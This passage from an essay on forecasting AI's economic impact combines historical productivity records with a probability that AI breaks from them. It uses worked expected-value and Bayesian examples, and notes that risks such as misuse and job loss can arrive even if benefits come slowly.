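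Other recent forecasts concern AI's abilities. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In a debate later in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel's forecast could come true without fast economic growth in 2030 if firms need years to make use of such systems.

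Even a correct growth forecast doesn't show who benefits. In Korinek's extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that total labour income barely changes, because 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. A claim that AI will make workers richer would therefore be wrong in this scenario, even though the country would be about a third richer.

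Growth also may not bring the kind of benefit people expected. John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1930 that people might work 15 hours a week within a hundred years. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reports that American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, but yearly hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. A forecast about leisure or wellbeing therefore needs its own base rate.

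### Combining the record with the chance of a break

A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether AI is exactly like electricity or entirely new. The calculation can include both possibilities, with *p* as the chance that AI breaks from the record:

expected gain = (1 − *p*) × gain if AI follows the record + *p* × gain if it breaks from it

Suppose the forecaster wants to know how much AI will add to yearly labour productivity growth over the next decade. If AI follows the record of earlier waves, 0.5 percentage points is a reasonable illustration, since it lies within the halved range from those waves. If AI breaks from that record, the forecaster might use 3 points, a little below the 3.5 that Haskel and Corrado report as the top of the range in published research.

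To derive *p*, the chance of a break, from a capability forecast, a forecaster must also estimate how likely the capability is to raise productivity across the economy. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2029. If the forecaster thinks such an explosion would have a 50% chance of raising productivity across the economy within the decade, *p* is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%. This leaves out slower routes to a break, so a forecaster who finds those plausible should use a higher figure.

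0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 3.0 = 0.75 points a year

The 0.75-point average combines two very different futures and may never be a good description of what happens. The most likely result is still about 0.5 points. A finance ministry that needs growth to rise by at least 1.5 points should calculate the chance of that directly. If the chance is 5% when AI follows the record and 90% when it breaks from it, the overall chance is 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 90%, or 13.5%. Two-thirds of that comes from the possibility of a break, so the ministry's answer depends mostly on *p*.

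New evidence can then change *p*. Suppose that by 2028 AI agents are redesigning work at many ordinary firms, and that their output per worker is rising quickly. The forecaster might think this has a 60% chance of happening if a break is under way and a 20% chance otherwise:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%

The expected gain rises from 0.75 to about 1.1 points a year. Another high score on an AI capability test should change *p* much less, because capabilities are likely to improve rapidly whether or not economic gains follow.

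### Capabilities and risks

The discount applies to claims about AI's benefits and is not evidence that AI systems are weak, because the historical record covers what happened after technologies already worked. Electric motors, for example, drove machinery reliably for decades before manufacturing productivity surged.

The discount doesn't apply to risks either. Many benefits depend on a large number of organisations changing how they work, but a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank needn't wait for the bank to reorganise. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for plausible, serious events without first agreeing on how probable they are. A government can therefore expect modest economic gains from AI and still have good reason to prepare for serious harm.

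AI can also cause serious harm even if its benefits arrive slowly. Acemoglu made the lowest productivity forecast in the table, yet *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026) lists him among the economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade if AI continues on its current course. A firm can replace workers with software that is only slightly cheaper, so the workers lose their jobs while productivity hardly rises.
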